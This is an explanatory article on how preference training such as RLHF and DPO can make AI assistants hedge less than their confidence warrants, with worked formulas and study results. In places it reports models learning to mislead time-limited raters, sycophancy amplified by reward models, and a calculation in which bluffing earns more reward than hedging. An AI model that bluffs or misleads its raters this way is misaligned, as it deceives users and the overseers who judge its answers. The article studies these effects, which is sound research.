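# Hedged and Shorter Answers under Preference Training: What Matching Style to Confidence Costs an AI Assistant

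## Matching an answer's style to the model's confidence, and how preference training works

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and picking from the likely ones. A model has much better grounds for some answers than for others, but its wording often doesn't show the difference. One remedy is confidence-matched style, in which the assistant gives firm, full answers when the model's internal confidence is high and tentative or brief ones when it is low. But developers train and test assistants largely on what human and automated judges prefer. If those judges mark tentative answers down, an assistant that matches its style to its confidence will score worse.

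Suppose someone asks in what year the first Tay Bridge, in Scotland, collapsed. An assistant could answer in four ways:

| Kind of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | The bridge collapsed in 1879. |
| With a strengthener | I'm confident that the bridge collapsed in 1879. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I think the bridge collapsed in 1879. |
| Abstention | I don't know what year the bridge collapsed. |

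The first three make the same correct claim. A strengthener is a phrase that expresses certainty, a hedge (some papers call it a weakener) expresses doubt, and a plain statement has neither. An abstention declines to answer for lack of knowledge. Plain statements also convey confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the "decisiveness" of a claim as the probability a reader would give it judging only by the response, and a bare "1879" is at or near the top of that scale.

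Matching style to confidence involves both tentative wording and shorter length, which can vary separately. An answer can be hedged and short ("Probably 1879"), firm and short ("1879"), or hedged and long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the remaining faults of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The distinction matters because raters who dislike hedges might not mind brevity, in which case an assistant could signal low confidence by saying less, with little loss in ratings. The model can also give a less precise answer, such as "in the 1870s", and state it firmly because it claims less.

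### Internal confidence and calibration

Internal confidence is the model's own probability that its answer is right. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of method: using the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, asking the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree, and asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Token probabilities take little extra computation, but many commercial products hide them. Repeated sampling doesn't need them, but it requires many extra calls to the model.

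Yona and her co-authors estimated confidence by sampling 20 more answers to each question and subtracting the share that contradicted the original answer from one. If 7 of 20 new answers to the Tay Bridge question gave a different year, confidence in "1879" would be 0.65. Their score for a single claim is one minus the absolute difference between decisiveness and confidence. A plain "1879" with a decisiveness of 1 would then score 0.65, while a hedged version that readers took to mean about 70% would score 0.95. Needlessly hedging a high-confidence claim lowers the score just as omitting a needed hedge does.

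Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a calibrated model puts its confidence at 0.45, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, it should be right about 45 times in 100. Consider three invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 74 right:

| Model | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Gap |
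|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated and informative | 90% on 60 questions, 50% on 40 | 54 of 60, 20 of 40 | 0 points |
| Overconfident | 95% on all 100 | 74 of 100 | 21 points |
| Calibrated and uninformative | 74% on all 100 | 74 of 100 | 0 points |

The usual summary statistic, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. It is 0, 0.21 and 0 for these models. The model in the last row scores 0 even though it states the same confidence for every answer, which doesn't help a reader pick out the errors. An assistant that hedged every answer equally would be just as unhelpful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) therefore separates calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from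 wrong ones.

They also favor hedging over abstention mainly because discrimination is weak. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and discrimination typical of published results. Reducing its errors to 5% through abstention meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. With hedging, readers would still see those answers, along with a warning.

An answer's wording can match either the model's internal confidence or the likelihood that the answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong year 20 times out of 20 has high internal confidence, so a firm answer matches that confidence but is still false. The 2026 paper calls this an "honest mistake". The earlier *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020) compared expressions like "Obviously, ..." and "I'm not sure, but..." with the likelihood that the answer was correct. Confidence-matched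 style is based on internal confidence instead, so it helps the reader only to the extent that this confidence predicts whether the answer is correct.

Models do not match their style to their confidence well by default. In the 2024 tests by Yona and colleagues, models given an ordinary question produced no hedges, even where their repeated answers conflicted. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the best average score to 0.70, compared with 0.5 for a model that always answers decisively. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that models' explanations were markedly over-assertive when their internal certainty was low. Newer models have the problem too. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) let each of 13 models use a word like "perhaps" however it liked, provided it did so consistently.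 For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a given phrase predicted the model's confidence in new sentences to within 0.11 on the same task, but the error rose to 0.26 on a different task.

Tao and colleagues are more hopeful about prompting, but they measure against correctness, and the gains are partial. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, telling GPT-5 mini to hedge when unsure cut the calibration error of its wording from 0.48 to 0.34.

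### How preference training works

Preference training teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the InstructGPT project established the standard method.

Training begins with a pre-trained model, which can only continue a text. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. It teaches the model to respond as an assistant and also gives it some habits of style.

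The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and raters say which they prefer. Raters are people paid to score or compare answers, while users are the people who ask the questions and want to know the answers. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The paper acknowledges that they might misjudge what a user had wanted, because they had only the prompt to go on. It also reports that OpenAI put helpfulness first during training and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, a choice that bears directly on hedging.

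*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the source of preferences as an oracle, which may be a human labeller or a scoring model.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the reward gap:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

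With no gap between the rewards, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from raters' choices. If they chose a plain statement over a hedged version of it 60% of the time, the implied gap would be the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

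The reward model is a second network that learns to supply these numbers. It typically starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and answer. For each pair in the data, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$-\log P(\text{preferred answer beats rejected answer})$$

If a reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the rejected one, its loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher instead, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. After many thousands of pairs, the model gives higher scores to answers with features that tend to appear in preferred answers.

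A comparison does not record why the rater chose one answer over the other. Raters might reject hedged answers because the wording irritates them, or because those answers were wrong more often. Either reason could lead the reward model to score "I'm not sure, but" lower, so this could happen even if no rater dislikes hedging itself.

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would push the model towards odd text that happens to score well, since the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in simplified notation is

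$$\text{average reward} \; - \; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ assign to the answers $\pi$ writes. An answer that has become ten times as likely since the start of training contributes a log-ratio of 2.3, which $\beta$ multiplies. A large $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ is small, the reward dominates, and even a slight difference in reward between hedged and plain answers can change the model's style a lot.

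Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the same objective and Bradley-Terry assumption, so if the pairs favour answers with fewer hedges, DPO can also train the model to hedge less.

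Developers often report the result as a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which an answer or a model is preferred. The largest InstructGPT model had a win rate of 85% against GPT-3, the model it started from.

Preference training is now a smaller part of training an assistant than it was in 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still revises, Lambert (2025) places it between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He describes the preference stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. This stage is therefore an obvious place to look for a bias against hedging, though InstructGPT's long-winded hedges suggest that the bias doesn't always run in that direction.

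### What would count as a penalty on hedges

A penalty on hedges is a drop in an answer's score or win rate when a hedge is added and nothing else changes. It could come from raters, reward models, users or language-model judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare answers in place of a person. These sources may disagree. Raters and reward models affect training directly. Language-model judges also supply training labels, and they produce many of the benchmark scores developers use to compare products. Users who dislike hedges might complain or stop using the product, even if their dislike never appeared in the training data.

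The penalty could also fall on all hedged answers or only on those that are right. Suppose a calibrated model hedges on 100 answers in which it has 60% confidence, and 60 of them are right. If hedging lowers the win rate by 10 points on right answers, it must raise it by 15 points on wrong ones to keep the average win rate the same. Such gains are possible only where the judge can tell which answers are wrong. A rater who does not know when the Tay Bridge fell, and does not look it up, can judge only the wording and so will treat right and wrong hedged answers alike.

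"People prefer confident answers" can mean several things, and studies often measure them separately. Satisfaction is how well the reader liked the answer. Perceived competence is how capable the reader thinks the assistant is, and trust is how far the reader expects its claims to be true. Reliance is whether the reader acts on the answer or checks it first. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but I think the bridge collapsed in 1879" might be satisfied, think the assistant a little less expert, and look the date up. In a study of perceived competence, the lower opinion of the assistant would count against hedging, while in a study of reliance, the check would count as a benefit if the date was wrong and as wasted effort if it was right.

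In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues consider the product-side objection that users want decisive answers and may read constant hedging as incompetence, an objection that conflates satisfaction with competence. They reply that their proposal covers factual claims, not creative work, and that a hedge in a long answer can apply to a single date or line of code. This limits how often readers would see a hedge, but barely addresses how they would react to one.

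Trust also depends on when one measures it. Ulmer and colleagues review experiments on human speakers in which confident people were more persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved inaccurate, while trust in hedged statements held up better. A rater comparing two answers usually judges them before finding out whether they are accurate.

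## How a small dislike of hedging can become a uniform style

Suppose, for illustration, that raters choose a plain statement over its hedged version 55 times in 100. Although this preference is slight, training on it could in theory produce an assistant that almost never hedges. The last stage of preference training moves probability towards whichever version scores higher, rather than reproducing the raters' 55:45 split. This continues until the penalty for drifting from the starting model outweighs the gain.

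### From a small gap in reward to a large change in style

How far the model should move has an exact answer. For a single question, training tries to maximise the average of

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

over the answers $y$ that the model $\pi$ writes. The first term is the answer's reward and the second is its contribution to the KL penalty. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two terms combine into one:

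$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training can't change $Z$, which depends only on the rewards and the starting model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the model that maximizes the objective is $\pi^*$. This is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

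Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation in full and build DPO on it. A year earlier, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had stated the result in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, which treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the mathematics to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

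For two versions of an answer that differ only in a hedge, $Z$ cancels out of the ratio:

$$\text{new odds of hedging} = \text{old odds} \times e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}$$

The gap is the plain version's reward minus the hedged version's. If raters choose the plain version 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts the gap at the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.20. If the starting model hedges 30% of the time, its odds of hedging are 0.43. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, training multiplies those odds by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.13. The odds fall to 0.058, which means the model hedges about 5% of the time.

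| $\beta$ | Multiplier on the odds | Hedging rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | Below 1% |

Developers don't all use the same $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues switched to 0.5 for summarisation, where the same dislike would remove only about a quarter of the hedges. The effect depends on the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$, so doubling every reward is equivalent to halving $\beta$.

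The multiplier equals 45/55 raised to the power $1/\beta$, which is the tenth power at $\beta = 0.1$. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on training models with verbal feedback, derives the same exponent and finds that a $\beta$ below 1 exaggerates the difference the feedback was meant to teach. Even at $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes the hedged version only 26% of the time, although raters choose it 45% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) explains that the final probability is the starting probability times the raters' preference, rescaled, so it also depends on how often the model hedged before training. If the model never hedged before training, it never will afterwards, however much raters prefer hedging.

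The KL penalty does little to protect hedges because a change of style increases it only slightly. Reducing the share of hedged answers from 30% to 5% raises the average reward by about 0.05. It also adds about 0.19 to the KL divergence, but after multiplication by $\beta$ the penalty grows by only 0.02. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They add that researchers can measure a model's uncertainty if it still spreads its probability over several answers. If training narrowed that spread too far, repeated samples would agree even where the model had poor grounds for its answer, and estimates of internal confidence would be too high.

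The 30% could be the average for a starting model that already matches its style to its confidence, for example by hedging on 60% of low-confidence questions and 10% of high-confidence ones. If raters dislike hedges equally on both, training at $\beta = 0.1$ cuts these rates to 17% and 1.5%. Training at $\beta = 0.05$ cuts them to 2.6% and 0.2%, so almost every answer is a plain statement. The remaining hedges are a better sign of doubt than before, because at $\beta = 0.1$ they are about 11 times as common on low-confidence questions as on high-confidence ones, up from 6 times. But readers would seldom see a hedge, and they could infer very little from its absence.

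### Evidence that training amplifies a tilt

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result. They apply it to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem covers any feature of an answer, including a hedge. Training makes a feature more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, the feature tends to accompany a higher value of $e^{r/\beta}$.

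They also tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. For factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated $N$ new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As $N$ grew, endorsements became more common on the questions where they had the higher average score, and rarer where corrections did. This supports the mechanism for agreement with the user, but not for hedging. It also means that selecting replies with a reward model can reduce a fault as readily as increase it, depending on the sign of the gap.

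Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimisation this sign depends on the average log-odds across pairs of answers, so a few strong preferences can outweigh a majority of weak ones. Suppose a question has ten hedged answers. Raters choose a plain statement over nine of them 55% of the time, but the tenth hedges so well that they choose the plain statement over it only 10% of the time. The plain statement wins 50.5% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds slightly favour hedging, and strong optimisation would overwhelmingly favour the tenth answer. If raters dislike clumsy hedges but like good ones, training could teach the model to hedge well.

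*Verbalized Sampling* reports a similar bias in which raters systematically favour familiar text. It says this bias plays a central role in mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's answers after training. Even a reward model that predicted raters' preferences perfectly would reproduce the bias. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that collapse is not inevitable, and that some models come out more varied than the people they imitate. It also reports that some model families lose most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in DPO, so an assistant with a uniform style may have acquired it before preference training began.

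### When hedging on uncertain questions would pay

So far the penalty for hedging has been the same on every question. But a rater who spots a mistake should penalize the hedge less, because a wrong "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1878" is less embarrassing than a wrong "1878". Whether this makes hedging worthwhile depends on how often raters notice mistakes.

Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, and $q$ the chance that the rater detects an error if there is one. A plain answer earns 1 if the rater detects no error and 0 if the rater does. A hedge costs $h$ when the rater detects no error, so the answer earns $1 - h$. When the rater does detect an error, the hedged answer keeps a reward of $m$. The chance of a detected error is $d = (1-p)q$, so the average rewards are

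$$\text{plain: } 1 - d \qquad\qquad \text{hedged: } (1-d)(1-h) + dm$$

Subtracting the plain reward from the hedged one leaves $d(h+m) - h$. Hedging therefore pays when

$$(1-p)\,q > \frac{h}{h+m}$$

If $h = 0.2$ and $m = 0.3$, values again chosen only for illustration, the right-hand side is 0.4. The highest confidence at which hedging is worthwhile falls quickly as raters miss more errors.

| Share of errors that raters detect | Hedging pays when the chance of being right is |
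|---|---|
| 100% | Below 60% |
| 75% | Below 47% |
| 50% | Below 20% |
| 40% or less | Never |

If raters miss half of all errors, a model that is right only 30% of the time would average a reward of 0.65 for plain answers and 0.625 for hedged ones, so it does better by bluffing. The formula also assumes that raters never mistake a right answer for a wrong one. If they did so at the same rate as they caught real errors, the reward would not depend on $p$, and hedging would increase the reward either on every question or on none.

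Raters do miss many errors, and preference training can make them miss more. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that raters with limited time accepted 41.0% of a model's wrong answers on a reading task before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards, which lowers $q$ from 0.59 to 0.35. With the same $h$ and $m$, hedging would raise the expected rating below a confidence of 32% before training, but never afterwards. New ratings of the trained model's answers would then give it even less reason to hedge.

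However, a model can match its style to its confidence to some extent even if hedging never earns the higher reward. The KL penalty keeps less-rewarded answers in use, and more of them remain when the reward gap is smaller. If these rewards are on the same scale as those in the amplification example, the two calculations can be combined. The table shows the hedging rate after training at $\beta = 0.1$ for a model that starts by hedging 30% of the time regardless of confidence.

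| Share of errors that raters detect | Questions with a 30% chance of being right | Questions with a 90% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Half | 25% | 7% |
| All | 66% | 9% |

Training leads to the same rate of hedging at both levels of confidence only if raters catch no errors. When raters catch half the errors, training still reduces hedging on both kinds of question, but it removes far more of the hedges from answers that didn't need them. On these questions, preference training would match style to confidence better while lowering the total number of hedges.

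*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a single-author preprint, argues that RLHF makes models uniformly confident because raters reward fluency and penalise admissions of doubt, so that in the resulting rewards "truth carries no gradient". In the terms used here, this would mean that $q$ is zero. DeVilling gives a verbal argument but no derivation, and the claim is too strong. Wen and colleagues' raters caught about a third of the wrong answers on the reading task even after RLHF, so the truth had some influence on what they approved.

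### What the calculations leave out

Real training only approximates $\pi^*$. A run that ends early could leave the hedging rate anywhere between 30% and 5%, and early stopping may matter more than the penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set distance. Korbak and colleagues distinguish failing to reach the target from choosing a bad one. Better optimisation fixes only the first problem, and here it would make hedging too rare, since $\pi^*$ itself hedges too little. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with a weak penalty the target itself tends to be concentrated, before any optimisation.

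When raters have only a mild preference, errors in the reward model can matter as much as the preference itself. A reward model that is off by five percentage points might estimate a 55% preference as 50%, which would leave the hedging rate at 30%, or as 60%, which would drop it below 1%. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming unlimited preference data, and they acknowledge that finite data could change the effects they predict.

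Assistants also learn from other rewards, including ones from programs that check only whether the final answer is correct. "1879" and "I'm not sure, but I think 1879" then get the same reward. The gap is zero and the multiplier is 1, so training on this reward doesn't change the odds of hedging, though it doesn't teach the model which questions to hedge on. Rewarding correctness might also help raters indirectly. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often.

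A developer who knew the size of the gap could cancel it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, a penalty on the reward for each answer that endorses the user's mistake. For hedging, the equivalent bonus of 0.20 on every hedged answer would hold the rate at 30%. But a flat bonus would also preserve whatever link between hedging and confidence the starting model had, so a model that hedged at random would continue to do so.

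Changing what raters value would have a larger effect. Korbak and colleagues list preparing rating guidelines among the non-technical decisions that shape a reward model, and DeVilling proposes training raters to penalise unjustified assertions. Such guidelines would lower $h$ and raise $m$. If $h$ fell from 0.2 to 0.05 and $m$ rose from 0.3 to 0.5, and raters caught only half of all errors, hedging would raise the expected rating at any confidence below 82%, instead of below 20%.

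## Hedges in human preference data and an early reward model

The 55:45 split in those calculations was an illustration, but real preference data give a similar figure. The first direct evidence came from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They counted hedges in the texts that raters had chosen and rejected, scored hedged wording with a reward model trained on those choices, compared language models before and after RLHF, and tested whether people rely on hedged answers. They concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty and that RLHF passes this bias on to models. They ran their tests in 2023 on models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, so the effects may differ in size in current assistants.

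### What raters chose

The preference data came from four public datasets: two from OpenAI (answers to questions, and summaries), Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" comparisons, and a set of instructions and answers whose name suggests it is synthetic. Zhou and colleagues searched the texts for hedges and strengtheners. Since every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, their percentages for the two groups also give the share of hedged texts that were chosen.

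| Wording | Chosen texts containing it | Rejected texts containing it | Share of texts with this wording that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

Hedges and strengtheners were both significantly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. The researchers therefore describe the bias as a dislike of doubt rather than a preference for certainty.

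The three comparisons don't fit together well. Hedged texts lose to strengthened ones by 8%, and strengthened texts lose to plain ones by 9%. If each kind of wording had a fixed appeal, hedged texts should therefore lose to plain ones by about 17%, but they lose by only 9%. Sampling error may explain part of this gap, but each comparison also uses different pairs of texts. Ulmer and colleagues found that how often such phrases appear depends heavily on the kind of text, so one comparison might consist mostly of summaries and another mostly of chat. In a summary, a "maybe" can come from the original post, in which case it doesn't reflect the model's confidence.

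Hedged texts may also have lost because they were worse. When Zhou and colleagues gave language models exam questions, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. Suppose the answers in the preference data differed by as much, and raters cared only about correctness. If raters could tell right answers from wrong ones in four pairs out of ten and chose at random in the rest, they would pick the hedged answer over the strengthened one about 46% of the time, which would account for the whole 8% difference.

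Tone is another possible cause. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that, across several preference datasets, people generally prefer answers that sound less human. "I think" and "I'm confident" both make an answer sound more like a person talking, which might help explain why both lose to plain text by the same margin. To separate these causes, researchers would have to add hedges to otherwise identical answers and collect new ratings.

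The effect is small even at face value. If "9% less often" means nine percentage points, raters favour plain texts by 54.5 to 45.5, a reward gap of 0.18. If it means that hedged texts won 91 times for every 100 wins by plain ones, the gap is 0.09. If the amplification argument is right, though, these gaps would cut a hedging rate of 30% to 7% and 14% respectively when $\beta$ is 0.1. The evidence on hedges is also limited, since at least nine in ten pairs contain no hedge in either text.

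### Newer preference data

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between models' answers. The votes date from June to August 2024. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the paper compared these labels with the votes.

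Their measure, called strength, is the agreement between labels and votes beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait separates the two answers. It runs from -1 to 1. Acknowledging more limitations or uncertainty had a strength of -0.05. For example, the trait could have separated the answers in a quarter of pairs, with voters choosing the more uncertain answer in 40% of those. Making more confident statements had a strength of +0.10, and the researchers report a similar preference for confidence in PRISM, a dataset of ratings by participants from many countries.

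The Arena result matches Zhou and colleagues' finding on doubt but not on certainty, since Arena voters did seem to like confident answers. But the label for confidence is unreliable. Two human labellers agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time, compared with 90% for which was more factually correct. Replacing Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the labeller could also reverse a result. GPT-5.1 Chat was rated less confident than GPT-4o under Gemini's labels, with a strength of -0.12, but more confident under Claude's, at 0.44. Voters also favoured answers that Gemini labelled as more factually correct, so some confident answers may have won because they were right. Findeis and colleagues caution that their figures show correlations and can't establish causes.

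The trait that voters disliked also combines admissions of a limitation, such as "As an AI, I don't have opinions", with answers that carry a warning, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1879". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked at some of these phrases separately in 29,347 PRISM ratings. Participants had scored up to four models' answers to the same prompt on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared answers within each conversation, adjusting for length, the model that wrote the answer and other features.

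An increase of one standard deviation in refusals and AI disclaimers was associated with a 2.14-point drop in ratings. For cautious phrases, such as "it is important to note" or advice to consult a professional, the change was 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.16. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, refusals and disclaimers still lowered ratings by 0.81 points. Neither list of phrases includes "I think" or "probably", so Chen and colleagues did not measure whether people penalize hedges. But their results suggest that part of the dislike found in Chatbot Arena may be for refusals and disclaimers, and that people don't mark down every kind of careful wording.

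A newer analysis, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), appears to point the other way. It compared the preferences of three language-model judges with people's, using 27,734 pairs of answers from the Chatbot Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, and searched automatically for recurring differences between the answers in each pair. One difference set "concrete structures, traditions, and measurable processes" against "flexibility or embracing uncertainty". People leaned towards flexibility and uncertainty, while all three judges leaned the other way. However, the analysis excluded questions with an objectively correct answer, and "embracing uncertainty" may describe the advice more than its wording. An assistant could tell someone to embrace uncertainty about a career without hedging. The finding is therefore weak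 evidence about hedged facts, though it does suggest that people can welcome an open-ended answer when there is no right one.

Developers also use language models to label preference data, and can include a rule for hedges in the instructions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) use closely related honesty rubrics, which score how well an answer's confidence matches its correctness. Both list "I guess" and "probably" as signs of uncertainty. On the second paper's five-point scale, an entirely wrong answer scores 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is not. An answer with significant mistakes scores 2 or 3, and "I don't know" scores 3. Hedging a wrong answer therefore adds a point if the labelling model detects the mistake. If labelling models apply such a rubric as written, the data would encourage hedging on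 wrong answers, although honesty is only one of the qualities they score.

### The reward model's scores

Zhou and colleagues next tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a project to build a public alternative to ChatGPT. Its developers had trained it on the same four datasets. The researchers gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". They used 30 common openings and 183 question-answer pairs. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those with strengtheners 0.82 and those with hedges -1.86.

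If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.88 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of the time. But in the training data, plain texts beat hedged ones only about 52% to 55% of the time. That slight preference can't by itself explain such a large gap, so the unusual inputs probably contributed.

All the openings were unfinished. "I think it's", for example, stops before naming the capital. Reward models learn from complete answers, so their scores for fragments may not carry over to full sentences. Some hedged openings may also have looked more like failures to answer. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", the second most common hedge in the language models' answers to exam questions, reads much like a refusal. If the 30 openings included phrases like this, the average score for hedges partly reflects a penalty on abstention.

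The low score for strengtheners is also hard to explain as a penalty on doubt. Strengtheners score 3.21 points below plain statements, a larger gap than the 2.67 points between strengtheners and hedges. The reward model may give lower scores to any preamble before an answer. In that case, doubt itself would account for only the 2.67 points, less than half of the full gap between plain statements and hedges. That would still imply that strengtheners beat hedges 94% of the time, so the test supports a penalty on hedges in this reward model, though the size of the penalty is much less certain. Researchers retested the same model alongside newer ones in 2026.

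### Hedging before and after RLHF

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same model at different stages of training to find out when models become overconfident. They used 49 prompts and 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Most of the prompts asked the model to say how certain it was, for example "Please answer the question and provide your certainty level". They then searched the answers for 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges they had collected by reading models' output.

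In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, davinci was the base model, text-davinci-002 had supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003 had RLHF. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, while text-davinci-003 used more strengtheners. The chat versions of Llama 2 also used more strengtheners relative to hedges than the base versions did, but they had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so we can't tell from that comparison which stage was responsible.

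The GPT-3 result is therefore the best evidence that the change came with RLHF, though it covers only one model family, and OpenAI may have changed other things between releases. It also suggests that supervised fine-tuning did not remove that family's preference for hedges. Whether this holds for current models depends partly on how often hedges appear in the example answers used for fine-tuning. None of the newer analyses described above counts hedges in those answers or repeats the phrase-by-phrase count of hedges in chosen and rejected texts.

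Some of the shift might have been justified, since a model that knows more has reason to hedge less. But among the nine deployed models that Zhou and colleagues tested, 47% of answers with strengtheners were wrong. These models used strengtheners in 20% of their answers and hedges in 14%. Only six of the nine used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. Claude 2 used the two about equally, and two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges. If RLHF does favour strengtheners, other parts of training can offset the effect.

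The comparison mainly shows which phrases models use when prompted to express certainty. When the prompt contained only the exam question, about 5% of answers had a hedge or strengthener. The rest were plain statements, the style the reward model scored highest.

### Which answers people relied on

Plain statements would do little harm if readers took them as neutral. Zhou and colleagues tested whether readers do by asking 25 people in the United States to play a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Each participant saw 106 questions about national capitals that few people know. They saw only the opening of Marvin's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later.

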